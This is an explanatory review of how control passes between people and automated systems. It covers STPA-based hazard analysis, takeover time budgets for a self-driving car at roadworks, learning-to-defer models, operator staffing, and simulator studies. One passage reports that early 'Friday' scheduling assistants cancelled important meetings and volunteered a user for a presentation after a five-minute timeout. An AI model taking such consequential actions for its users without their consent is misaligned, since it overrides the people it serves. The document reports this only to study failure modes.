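Combinations of commands show what each partner does but reveal little about how fast each one makes decisions. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines risk through decision loops. "Left shifting" means moving analysis to an earlier stage of design, when changes are cheaper.

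A decision loop has four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations imply), decide and act. Following earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues, Larwood and colleagues draw one loop for the human and another for the machine, with arrows wherever information passes between them. An arrow normally ends at the receiver's "observe" step, because a message has no effect until the receiver notices it.

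The loops may run at very different speeds. For example, if the car revises its plan ten times a second and the driver needs six seconds to make sense of the traffic, the car completes 60 loops while the driver completes part of one. By the time the driver decides how to respond to the car's first message, the car may have changed its plan several times. Faster processing in the car does not help, and it can make things worse if every revision reaches the driver.

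Larwood and colleagues begin with a diagram of who does what and mark every point where human and machine interact. They then apply a general list of failures to each point, adapt the failures to the system, and trace their causes and effects through the diagram. The list comes from two sets of questions. One concerns what the person intends, and sorts behaviour into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. The other concerns the machine's output, including its accuracy and bias, how much it varies when the input stays the same, how much it changes when the input changes slightly, how the machine handles uncertainty, and whether it still works near its operating limits.

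They illustrate this with an invented AI assistant for air traffic control. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The assistant recommends a new landing order, and the controller may accept it or work out another. Their table lists three failures in the recommendation. The version here adds a last column with a parallel for the car.

| General failure | The air traffic assistant | A parallel for the car at the roadworks |
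|---|---|---|
| The output is unstable | The recommended order keeps changing | A takeover request flickers on and off at the edge of the operating limits |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The controller cannot make sense of the recommendation | A warning symbol means nothing to the driver |
| The person cannot understand the output in time | The recommendation takes the controller too long to work out | The driver has to read a paragraph about why the system is stopping |

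Larwood and colleagues consider the case in which the controller cannot make sense of the assistant's recommendation. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the assistant altogether, which is disuse. Under pressure, the controller might instead accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. They trace the failure back to two possible causes. The data may lie at the edge of the assistant's operating limits, or small changes in the data may be causing large changes in the recommended order.

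This tracing also shows why the order of components matters. Two unstable components in a row can amplify a small disturbance, while a component that does not respond to small fluctuations can dampen it. For instance, a car could keep a takeover request active until it is well inside its operating limits again, so that the request does not flicker on and off.

Larwood and colleagues deliberately limit the example. The system is hypothetical, and they fill in only part of their table. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft with a fuel emergency land earlier. They do not show that an assistant would have helped, or that their method would have exposed a flaw that ordinary design work misses. They say the method is not exhaustive and should supplement established work on human factors and system safety.

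### Coordination between partners

STPA-Coordination, another extension of STPA, came from MIT before STPA-Teaming. Kip Johnson (2017), who is not the Matthew Johnson who led the work on coactive design, presents it in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*. The method starts from partners who depend on each other's decisions. It adds four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that good coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson compared its results with an official hazard analysis for bringing uncrewed aircraft into shared airspace, and reported that STPA-Coordination gave additional insight into hazardous scenarios.

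Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination differs from communication. In the car, the system could send the driver a clear message that it will stop steering in ten seconds, and the driver could reply that the hands-free call will take another minute. They would have communicated without arranging for anyone to steer. Pennington and colleagues modelled a crewed aircraft with a drone as its wingman. A follow-up article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), covers human-autonomy teams more generally.

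*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, combined the method with observations of real operators. Trainees on a five-day military course controlled up to three drones. They alternated between mission operator, who assigned tasks and watched the results, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes from both simulated and live flights.

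Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, especially while switching roles, and this delayed the start of tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes came so rapidly that operators missed things. The drones' automatic fallback worked reliably when a radio link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue with an earlier task.

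These observations are stronger evidence than a theoretical list because the problems occurred. However, they came from a small training programme at the institute that runs the drone research, and Stensrud and colleagues did not compare STPA-Coordination with another method. An attentive instructor might have noticed many of the same problems without it. The researchers also acknowledge that simulators lack the time pressure and emotional stress of real operations, so good coordination in a simulator may not carry over to the field.

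### Eight ways for a transfer to fail

The table below combines these methods to list eight failures, each with an invented example involving the car at the roadworks. The last column shows which failures come from the sources or adapt their categories, and which are a synthesis.

| Failure | The car at the roadworks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in control | The system stops steering while the driver is still reading. | Source: a gap in authority, in Kopeikin |
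| Both in control | The driver steers around the cones while the system steers back towards its lane. | Source: an overlap in authority, in Kopeikin |
| Request too late | The takeover request sounds when the cones are three seconds away. | Adapted: delayed feedback, in Leveson and Thomas |
| Request never made | Old lane markings continue through the roadworks, so the system does not detect that it has left its operating limits. | Adapted: missing feedback, in Leveson and Thomas |
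| Settings that differ across the transfer | The system has been holding the wheel against a crosswind. The driver takes over with the wheel straight, and the car swerves. | Synthesis, based partly on the earlier example of ice on a wing |
| Mistaken belief about who has control | The driver touches the wheel and assumes that the system has switched off, but it needs a firmer pull. | Source: beliefs about other controllers, in Leveson and Thomas |
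| Too many requests at once | A route change, a low battery and a takeover request all reach the driver within a few seconds. | Source: alert overload, in Stensrud and colleagues |
| Inability to take authority back | The driver turns the wheel, but the system treats this as an accidental knock and keeps steering. | Synthesis, based partly on the thrust reversers in Leveson and Thomas |

Some of these failures cause others. A driver who wrongly believes that the system is steering will leave nobody in control, and one who wrongly believes that it has switched off may struggle against it. Failures can also occur together. The Tupolev's pilots could not use the reversers, yet believed that the reversers would deploy.

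Requests of a single kind can be enough to overload an operator. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, a computer plans routes for a fleet of drones and submits each plan to an operator for approval. If the computer revises its plans too often, the operator is always reviewing a new plan and never approves one. Remote staff who look after many driverless cars could face a similar problem if one set of roadworks stopped several cars at once.

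Preventing one failure can make another more likely. If a light touch on the wheel switches the system off, the driver can always take authority back, but a knee against the wheel might switch it off unnoticed and leave nobody in control. Requiring a firm pull reduces that risk, but the driver may then have to struggle against the system when they mean to steer. Earlier takeover requests give the driver more time to react but are more likely to be false warnings, which is the trade-off that Inagaki and Sheridan describe. Hazard analysis can reveal these trade-offs, but to choose a setting, the designer also needs to know how often each failure occurs and how bad it is.

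### Possibility and frequency

STPA does not supply those frequencies. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and say that an unsafe command need not lead to an accident every time. An analyst can rank the entries by the severity of the losses they might cause, since each entry traces back to a loss. But a driver who misreads an icon every week and one who faints at the exact moment of a request may both be listed as ways to leave nobody in control, and the list would not show which to spend the budget on.

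Supporters of STPA reasonably reply that a wrong number can be worse than none. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on the matrix that the US Department of Defense uses to grade risks, argues that such grading overlooks hazards that nobody can quantify. Both points are reasons not to trust poor estimates, but good estimates are still needed, because a carmaker choosing between a louder warning and a longer time budget makes some estimate whether or not it writes it down.

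The results also depend on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, so the analyst has to decide what belongs in it. If the diagram for the car omits the road authority that moves the cones overnight, the analyst may never consider that the map could be out of date. The list of four types of unsafe command may be complete, but nobody can list every context in which a command might be unsafe.

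The list also depends on the analyst's skill and time, so two competent analysts could produce different lists for the same car. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours modelling their drone wingman, and they suggest that the later steps demanded more creativity and expertise.

It is also unclear how well engineers can turn such lists into software they can verify. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA produces precise requirements from which engineers can derive executable specifications. However, CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, an undated problem statement from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that no current method links the properties a whole system must preserve to requirements suitable for formal verification, particularly for human-machine teams. For example, "The system must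 not stop steering until the driver is in control" is a good requirement, but a programmer still has to decide what the car should measure to tell whether the driver is in control.

People's reactions are the hardest part of a hazard analysis to fill in without testing. Neogi and colleagues explain that the standard hazard analysis for aircraft requires analysts to describe how the crew will respond to each failure. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the standards committees to address such human considerations, and specialists accept that crews do not always react as designers expect. Manufacturers check these descriptions in their own ways, including simulations with pilots, but the industry has no well-established guide to best practice. Neogi and colleagues expect new divisions of work between people and machines to leave more of these descriptions without past experience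 to support them, so analysts will need dedicated studies and new measurements.

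## Mathematical models of when to transfer control

Mathematical models can estimate how often a driver would not be ready to take control within a ten-second time budget, if someone can supply the times, costs and abilities the models require.

### The time condition

A driver who receives a takeover request has to notice it, understand the traffic, act, and then steady the car. The takeover is safe only if the budget is longer than all four steps together:

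time budget > noticing + understanding + acting + stabilising

These times vary between drivers, and for the same driver from day to day, so the important quantity is the probability that their sum exceeds the budget. Suppose the median total is six seconds and some takeovers take much longer. The table uses an invented lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 0.5).

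| Time budget | Takeovers that are not complete in time |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 50% |
| 8 seconds | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 15% |
| 15 seconds | 3.3% |
| 20 seconds | 0.8% |

With a six-second budget, the median driver takes over just in time, so half of all takeovers are late. Even with 15 seconds, a commuter who receives one request a week would be late once or twice a year on average. A late takeover does not necessarily cause a crash, but it leaves the car with no safety margin.

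Designers who measure each step of a takeover separately may underestimate how long slow takeovers take. Suppose the time for each of the four steps has a standard deviation of one second. If the times vary independently, a slow step is often offset by a quick one, and the standard deviation of the total is two seconds. But a drowsy driver may be slow at all four steps, and if the times are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total is four seconds. The time available also varies, because sensors detect some hazards later than others. Designers can measure takeover times in a driving simulator, but they also need to know how often the car will give drivers short notice.

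### Planning who decides, and for how long

The time condition does not determine what a machine should do when nobody answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe meeting this problem in their research group at the University of Southern California. Members each had a software assistant named Friday, whose hardest regular decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew but might not reply, and colleagues could be left waiting in the meeting room.

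The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so the developers made it decide alone if none came within five minutes. Several errors followed. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director and, on another occasion, volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

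The response times help explain why a fixed limit worked badly. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, 37% of requests at the desk and 92% of those on the handheld would still be unanswered after five minutes. The decision would then return to the software, which had asked the user because it could not determine the answer.

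Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. A "transfer-of-control strategy" sets out who holds a decision, for how long, and who holds it next. For example, H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then lets the software agent decide. A strategy can also include actions that buy time, marked D, such as postponing the meeting. To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average benefit after costs:

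EU = ∫ *P*(*t*) × [*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*, for *t* from 0 to infinity

- *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time *t*, given who holds it at that moment.
- *EQ*(*t*) is the expected quality of that decision. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by what the outcome is worth.
- *W*(*t*) is the cost to the team of having waited until *t*.

An action that gains time carries a fixed penalty, but the harm from waiting then builds up as if the clock had moved back by the time gained.

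Imagine a meeting that starts in ten minutes. A decision by the user is worth 10 points and one by Friday is worth 6. Waiting costs nothing until the meeting starts and 2 points a minute afterwards, and postponing the meeting by 15 minutes costs 1 point. With the response times above, the invented values give these results:

| Strategy | User at desk | User on handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
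| Friday asks and waits indefinitely | 8.6 | −91.6 |
| Friday asks, then decides after 10 minutes | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Friday asks, postpones after 10 minutes, and decides after 25 | 9.8 | 6.5 |

Postponing is worthwhile when the user is at the desk, because a reply will probably come in the extra 15 minutes. When the user is on the handheld, a reply probably won't come in that time, so the delay does more harm than good. Scerri and colleagues found more generally that extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high.

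They also worked out that a machine should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the amount by which the human's decision would be better. In the example, a user at the desk who has not replied by the start of the meeting will take another five minutes on average, so the machine would lose 10 points by waiting to gain 4. But a time limit is not always an improvement. If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, a machine that was right to ask is also right to keep waiting, because the expected loss and gain from further waiting never change.

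The new version of Friday ran from June to December 2000 with ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, it never repeated the earlier errors. This was real use, but the developers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

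A Level 3 car follows H(10)A, with seconds in place of minutes, if it alerts its driver to take over and stops by itself after ten seconds without a response. Halving the car's speed would give the driver twenty seconds instead of ten, which would reduce late takeovers in the invented distribution from 15% to under 1%. This calculation leaves out the distance the car covers while it slows and the risk that the driver behind does not expect it to brake.

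### Training a machine to pass cases on

Friday's developers had to estimate how good its decisions were. Machine-learning researchers have tried to train models to predict, from examples, when a person would do better. In "learning to defer", the model either answers a case itself or refers it to a person.

Earlier systems handed a case to a person whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that this amounts to assuming the person is equally reliable on every case. They give the example of a skin cancer detection model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at this, the model should answer even though its confidence is low.

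Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss, a quantity that training should make as small as possible:

*L* = E[ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

Here *x* is the case, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the person's. The model hands the case to the person when *r*(*x*) is 1 and answers it itself when *r*(*x*) is 0. 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is therefore the team's error rate. It is lowest if the model hands over a case whenever the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the chance that the model's best answer is right.

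The cases this rule passes to a person may not be the ones a designer expects. Suppose that 80 of every 100 scans are ordinary and 20 are hard. A model is right on 90% of the ordinary scans and 60% of the hard ones, and a doctor is right on 95% and 55%. The model alone gets 84 right. The team gets 83 right if the model passes the doctor the hard scans, where it is least confident, and 88 if it passes the ordinary ones instead.

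That arrangement leaves the doctor with four-fifths of the work. Mozannar and Sontag account for the burden of asking the doctor by adding a penalty to each referral. If the penalty is 0.06 of an error, it exceeds the gain of 0.05 on an ordinary scan, and the model should keep every case.

A model cannot easily learn from an error count directly, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next while training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train on a smooth substitute:

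−log *p*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*) × log *p*(defer)

The model divides its probability, *p*, among all the answers and the option to defer. The first term rewards probability on the right answer. The second rewards probability on deferring, but only in cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this substitute leads to the best rule above, if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. Training also requires a record of the person's past answers.

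Neither of these formulas includes the person's response time, although the car at the roadworks, unlike a scan, cannot wait. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) adds queues, using the example of an online platform where each post that the AI passes on waits until a moderator is free to review it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the cost of passing on a case depends on the current backlog, and the system learns the right answer only after an expert has dealt with the case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes related work by Nguyen and colleagues, who built workload limits into the training. When the queue is long, a machine may do better to keep a case that it would pass on if an expert were free.

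### How many machines one person can serve

"Fan-out" is the number of machines that one person can look after. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula, which it credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. A robot that can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, meaning one person can handle up to ten such robots.

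*FleetScape* (2026) applies a version of this formula to a drone-control system. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Each manual takeover took 38 seconds, including five to understand the drone's situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could serve about seven drones. The study then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. The five-second allowance may be too short for a large fleet, since a pilot returning to a drone after attending to fourteen others has more to catch up on.

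Experiments give similar numbers. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, but they thought the figure depended heavily on the task.

Staffing calculations for a fleet use the same ratio. If 100 driverless vehicles each need a remote operator's help for 30 seconds every two hours, the requests take up 100 × 30 = 3,000 seconds in every 7,200, or 0.42 of one operator's time. If each vehicle needs help every six minutes instead, the same 3,000 seconds of work arrive every 360 seconds, and the fleet needs 8.3 operators. Halving the rate of requests saves as much staff time as halving the time each one takes.

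At 0.42, the single operator is free more than half the time, but if requests arrive at random, 42% of them come while the operator is busy and wait about 26 seconds on average. That is acceptable for a vehicle parked at the kerb but far too long for one with a ten-second limit. A second operator would cut the share of requests that have to wait to about 7%, although both operators would be idle for most of their shift. Fleet owners may find it hard to justify paying for this idle time, but it keeps the waits short.

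*Reverse to Advance* (2026), on training robots, makes a similar calculation from measurements of a single robot. Ten robots would occupy their shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper cautions that these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times. Operators may manage some overlap, since *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, found that people could handle several requests at once within certain limits. However, its participants were alert and rested.

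### Requests with a shared cause

Staffing based on averages works best when vehicles need help independently of one another. A power cut that knocks out a city's traffic lights, as in San Francisco, can cause a whole fleet to request help at once. In the invented fleet, 100 simultaneous requests would keep one operator busy for 50 minutes. If this happened once a month, it would raise the operator's average workload only from 0.417 to 0.418, even though extra staff are most needed during such an event.

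*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. If 147,000 vehicles needed help at once, there would be nearly eight for each operator, and the last vehicles would wait more than half an hour even with every operator on duty.

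Requests for help can also arrive in batches without a disaster. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote-driving centre in which one vehicle's loss of autonomy creates a batch of jobs, because the system also requests help with the next stretch of road. Basing staffing on the number of vehicles rather than the number of jobs would leave the centre with too few people.

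More staff can help with small surges, but no company is likely to keep one operator for each vehicle in case of a blackout. A fleet therefore has to be able to wait safely. In the framework of Scerri and colleagues, the vehicles need a way to gain time with little disruption. A car can do this by pulling over, but if it stops in a junction, it soon holds up everyone else.

### People whose ability changes

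These models usually treat human ability as known and fixed. Scerri and colleagues assumed that any user who answered was right. Madras and colleagues treated the person as a fixed "black box" and tested their method with simulated decision-makers.

Evidence from radiology does not support this assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At these rates, false alarms among 1,000 healthy women would rise from about 173 to 283. A model that used the morning's average would hand radiologists too few cases in the early morning and too many in the late morning.

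Mou and colleagues trained a model to track how a person's chance of being right changes over time. They tested it on an image-sorting task, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed as it had for three real people. The human-machine team's accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a model that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed those people's actual answers, although they could not distinguish the smallest from chance. In a test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated how much accuracy changed over time, so those gains are a poor guide to what to expect in a hospital. They have not tried the method with working clinicians.

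Most of the benefit came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, as long as the expert followed the same curve as in training. A simple timetable might therefore provide much of the benefit, but it would not account for someone having slept badly.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models human ability as a function of workload rather than time. Its simulated expert improves over the first few cases and then tires. In one version, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. Each case the machine passes on adds to the expert's fatigue, so the machine has to reserve the expert for cases where human help is most useful. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods for the same share of human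 work, but its experts are simulated and do not recover during a session.

Passing a case to a person can change how well that person decides. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that telling people the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false-negative errors. Doctors' accuracy when working alone is therefore an unreliable guide to their accuracy on cases the AI refers to them. To train a deferral model properly, developers would need answers from people who knew that the AI had passed them the case.

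Zhang and colleagues also leave out Bainbridge's point that skills fade without practice. They assume that a person stays fresh while the machine handles cases and is otherwise unaffected. If Bainbridge is right, it might be better to send people some cases that the machine could have handled, accepting a small loss now to keep them in practice. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra referrals for a different reason. Their system receives the expert's answers only on the cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases to a tired expert, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered.

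## Driving-simulator experiments on taking back control

To apply the time condition, a designer needs to know how long drivers take to regain control. Most available figures come from driving simulators, because researchers can safely put every driver through the same emergency there.

### How the experiments work

A participant sits in a mock-up of a car in front of large screens. The simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, talks or does a memory test. A sound or message then signals the participant to take over because something is blocking the road, and the participant has to brake or steer around it.

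Researchers measure the time and quality of takeovers. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or pedals, so most published figures leave out the last step of the time condition, steadying the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) counts moving the hands and feet back into position as a separate step.

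Measures of takeover quality include the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision during the manoeuvre. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if speed and direction stayed the same.

Experiments vary a good deal in their details, as three recent ones show. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied how much time drivers need and want to take over. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of hazard. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what drivers would do just after taking over. Two of the three teams used an "n-back" task, in which the participant has to notice when an item matches the one *n* steps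 earlier.

| | Liang and colleagues | Azimi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 57, aged 18 to 72 | 38, average age 28 | 41, aged 20 to 35 |
| Takeovers per driver | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| Hazard | A collision ahead on a motorway | A pedestrian who stops in the road, or a crashed car | Roadworks in one lane of a motorway |
| Task before the request | n-back at three levels of difficulty | None, a conversation or an n-back task | None, a video, a phone game or a book |
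| Time budget | 7 seconds | Fixed by a trigger point on the road | 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds |

### How long drivers take

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared drivers who had five or seven seconds to take back control with drivers in ordinary manual driving. Drivers who had five seconds decided faster but generally reacted worse. According to Liang and colleagues, many later experiments adopted the seven-second limit.

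In a 2014 experiment, Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler timed the separate steps of taking back control. With five seconds of warning, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. With seven seconds of warning, the figures were 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. Drivers responded slightly later when they had more time, but kept most of the extra time for the manoeuvre. Sun and colleagues cite a similar estimate from later work, that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time.

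These experiments all tested urgent takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent ones, such as a planned exit from the motorway. They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car travels about 59 metres in the shortest time and about 800 metres in the longest. The drivers responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they were busy with another task.

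The slowest drivers might have responded faster if they had needed to, since nothing forced them to hurry. But the range of response times still matters for planned takeovers, which are probably more common than urgent ones. Eriksson and Stanton object that designers relied on average response times.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies to find out what affects how long drivers take to take back control. Drivers took longer on average if they were holding a device such as a phone, if their other task required them to look at something, or if they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment. They also took longer if they got no request or only a visual one than if they heard or felt it. They were quicker when the situation was more urgent. A takeover time measured in an emergency therefore underestimates how long the same driver would take on a quiet road.

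Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in this meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 takeovers, with a long tail of slow ones. That is about four takeovers per study, so each of the 520 times is probably an average for a group of drivers. If so, individual drivers' times must have varied even more.

### Why a quick response can be a poor one

A driver whose hands reach the wheel after a second and a half can steer but may not yet know where to steer. Reaching for the wheel is a practised movement, while understanding the traffic means finding the other vehicles, judging their speeds and predicting where they will go. Sun and colleagues describe hands on the wheel and eyes on the road as only weakly related to a safe takeover. They cite, among other studies, a 2018 test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, in which some drivers expected the car to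 deal with an obstacle and crashed into it while looking straight at it with their hands on the wheel.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, one driver responded promptly but still crashed. The driver had an eight-second time budget and braked after about one second, some 190 metres before the roadworks, which was an excellent takeover by the usual measure. The driver then changed lanes and collided with a car coming up from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking control. The driver's car had covered 145 metres in that time, an average of about 56 km/h, while the surrounding traffic was set to travel at about 80 km/h. Braking early dealt with the roadworks but probably increased the danger from traffic behind.

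Liang and colleagues gave all drivers the same seven seconds to take over, and those who responded sooner generally drove better afterwards, so a quick response is not harmful in itself. Gold and colleagues found the opposite relationship because they made drivers hurry by giving them less time. A driver may respond quickly because they were already following the traffic, or because they feel they have no time to check it. An experiment that records only takeover time cannot distinguish these two cases.

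### Losing track of the task

Experiments on being out of the loop began long before cars could drive themselves. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published a study in which people made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

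In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on various kinds of automation and found a "lumberjack effect", in which automation improved results in routine operation but worsened them when it failed. The harm was most likely to appear when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Any system that steers a car chooses actions, even if the driver is supposed to supervise it.

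Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning later tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room and found no such trade-off. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about control rooms, their result may not apply to cars, because nuclear operators rehearse failures as part of their job and few motorists do.

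### Traffic, hazards and mental load

Drivers in the Delft experiment by Liang and colleagues always had seven seconds to take over. As traffic increased from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They were also less satisfied, felt at greater risk and were more likely to want extra time. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision, made them feel less safe and lowered their satisfaction, but it did not significantly affect braking, steering or how much time they wanted.

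Azimi and colleagues also found that the situation on the road mattered more than the driver's other task. They timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first use of the controls until the car had stopped or passed the hazard, so their figures exclude reaction time. Without another task, drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian, 6.5 seconds longer than for the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared, compared with 2.1 for the crashed car.

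It is hard to tell what caused this difference. Only the pedestrian was moving, but the two hazards also differed in urgency and in how much time the driver had. The pedestrian consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed car. A longer manoeuvre is also not necessarily worse, because stopping for a person takes longer than changing lanes around a car.

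The finding that mental load made little difference is also uncertain. The n-back task changed the average length of the pedestrian manoeuvre by only 0.05 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, so a two-second effect, which would matter on a motorway, is still possible. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too seldom to capture a brief swerve. Neither the conversation nor the n-back task involved a handheld device, which the meta-analysis had linked to slower takeovers.

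Drivers in Azimi and colleagues' experiment unexpectedly rated mental demand 1.3 points lower with the n-back task than with no task, for which the average rating was 3.9. The researchers suggest that watching an automated car for a rare emergency is tiring, and that a light task keeps the mind occupied. Alternatively, drivers may have neglected the task and watched the road. Azimi and colleagues propose that future cars might give drivers a simple task instead of only having them watch.

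This proposal needs better evidence, mainly because the task did not lead to measurably better takeovers. The researchers also cite the lower total number of sweating bursts, a sign of arousal, in drivers who had a task. But the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly, so the total may be lower only because those recordings were shorter. Drivers also gave their ratings after the takeover, so the emergency may have affected their memory of the drive.

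### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

If some drivers need two seconds to respond and others need six, a car could give them different amounts of warning. Liang and colleagues propose to calculate the time budget in two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre once the driver has responded. To set its length, the researchers asked drivers after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked. Drivers who responded within about two seconds wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and slower ones wanted 5.30. The resulting rule adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 to longer ones. A driver expected to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds in total, and one expected to need five would get 10.3.

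The rule has a flaw at the point where it switches. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 would get only 8.4. The slower driver would have almost a second less. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the same preferences, which avoids this problem:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14

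Performance levelled off at buffers of five to six seconds, but the experiment did not vary the buffer directly. Every driver had seven seconds, so those with a six-second buffer had responded within about a second. Comparing long and short buffers therefore meant comparing quick responses with slow ones. Heavy traffic or poor skill could both slow a driver's response and make the manoeuvre worse, and more time might not help with either.

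Liang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Li and colleagues varied the buffer, giving drivers three, four, five or six seconds. All the drivers took over successfully, and four seconds was the most popular. In another experiment, on two-stage warnings, drivers preferred seven seconds between the stages, and a nine-second interval led them to pay more attention to their other task. Longer warnings may therefore stop helping at some point, but that point differs between these studies.

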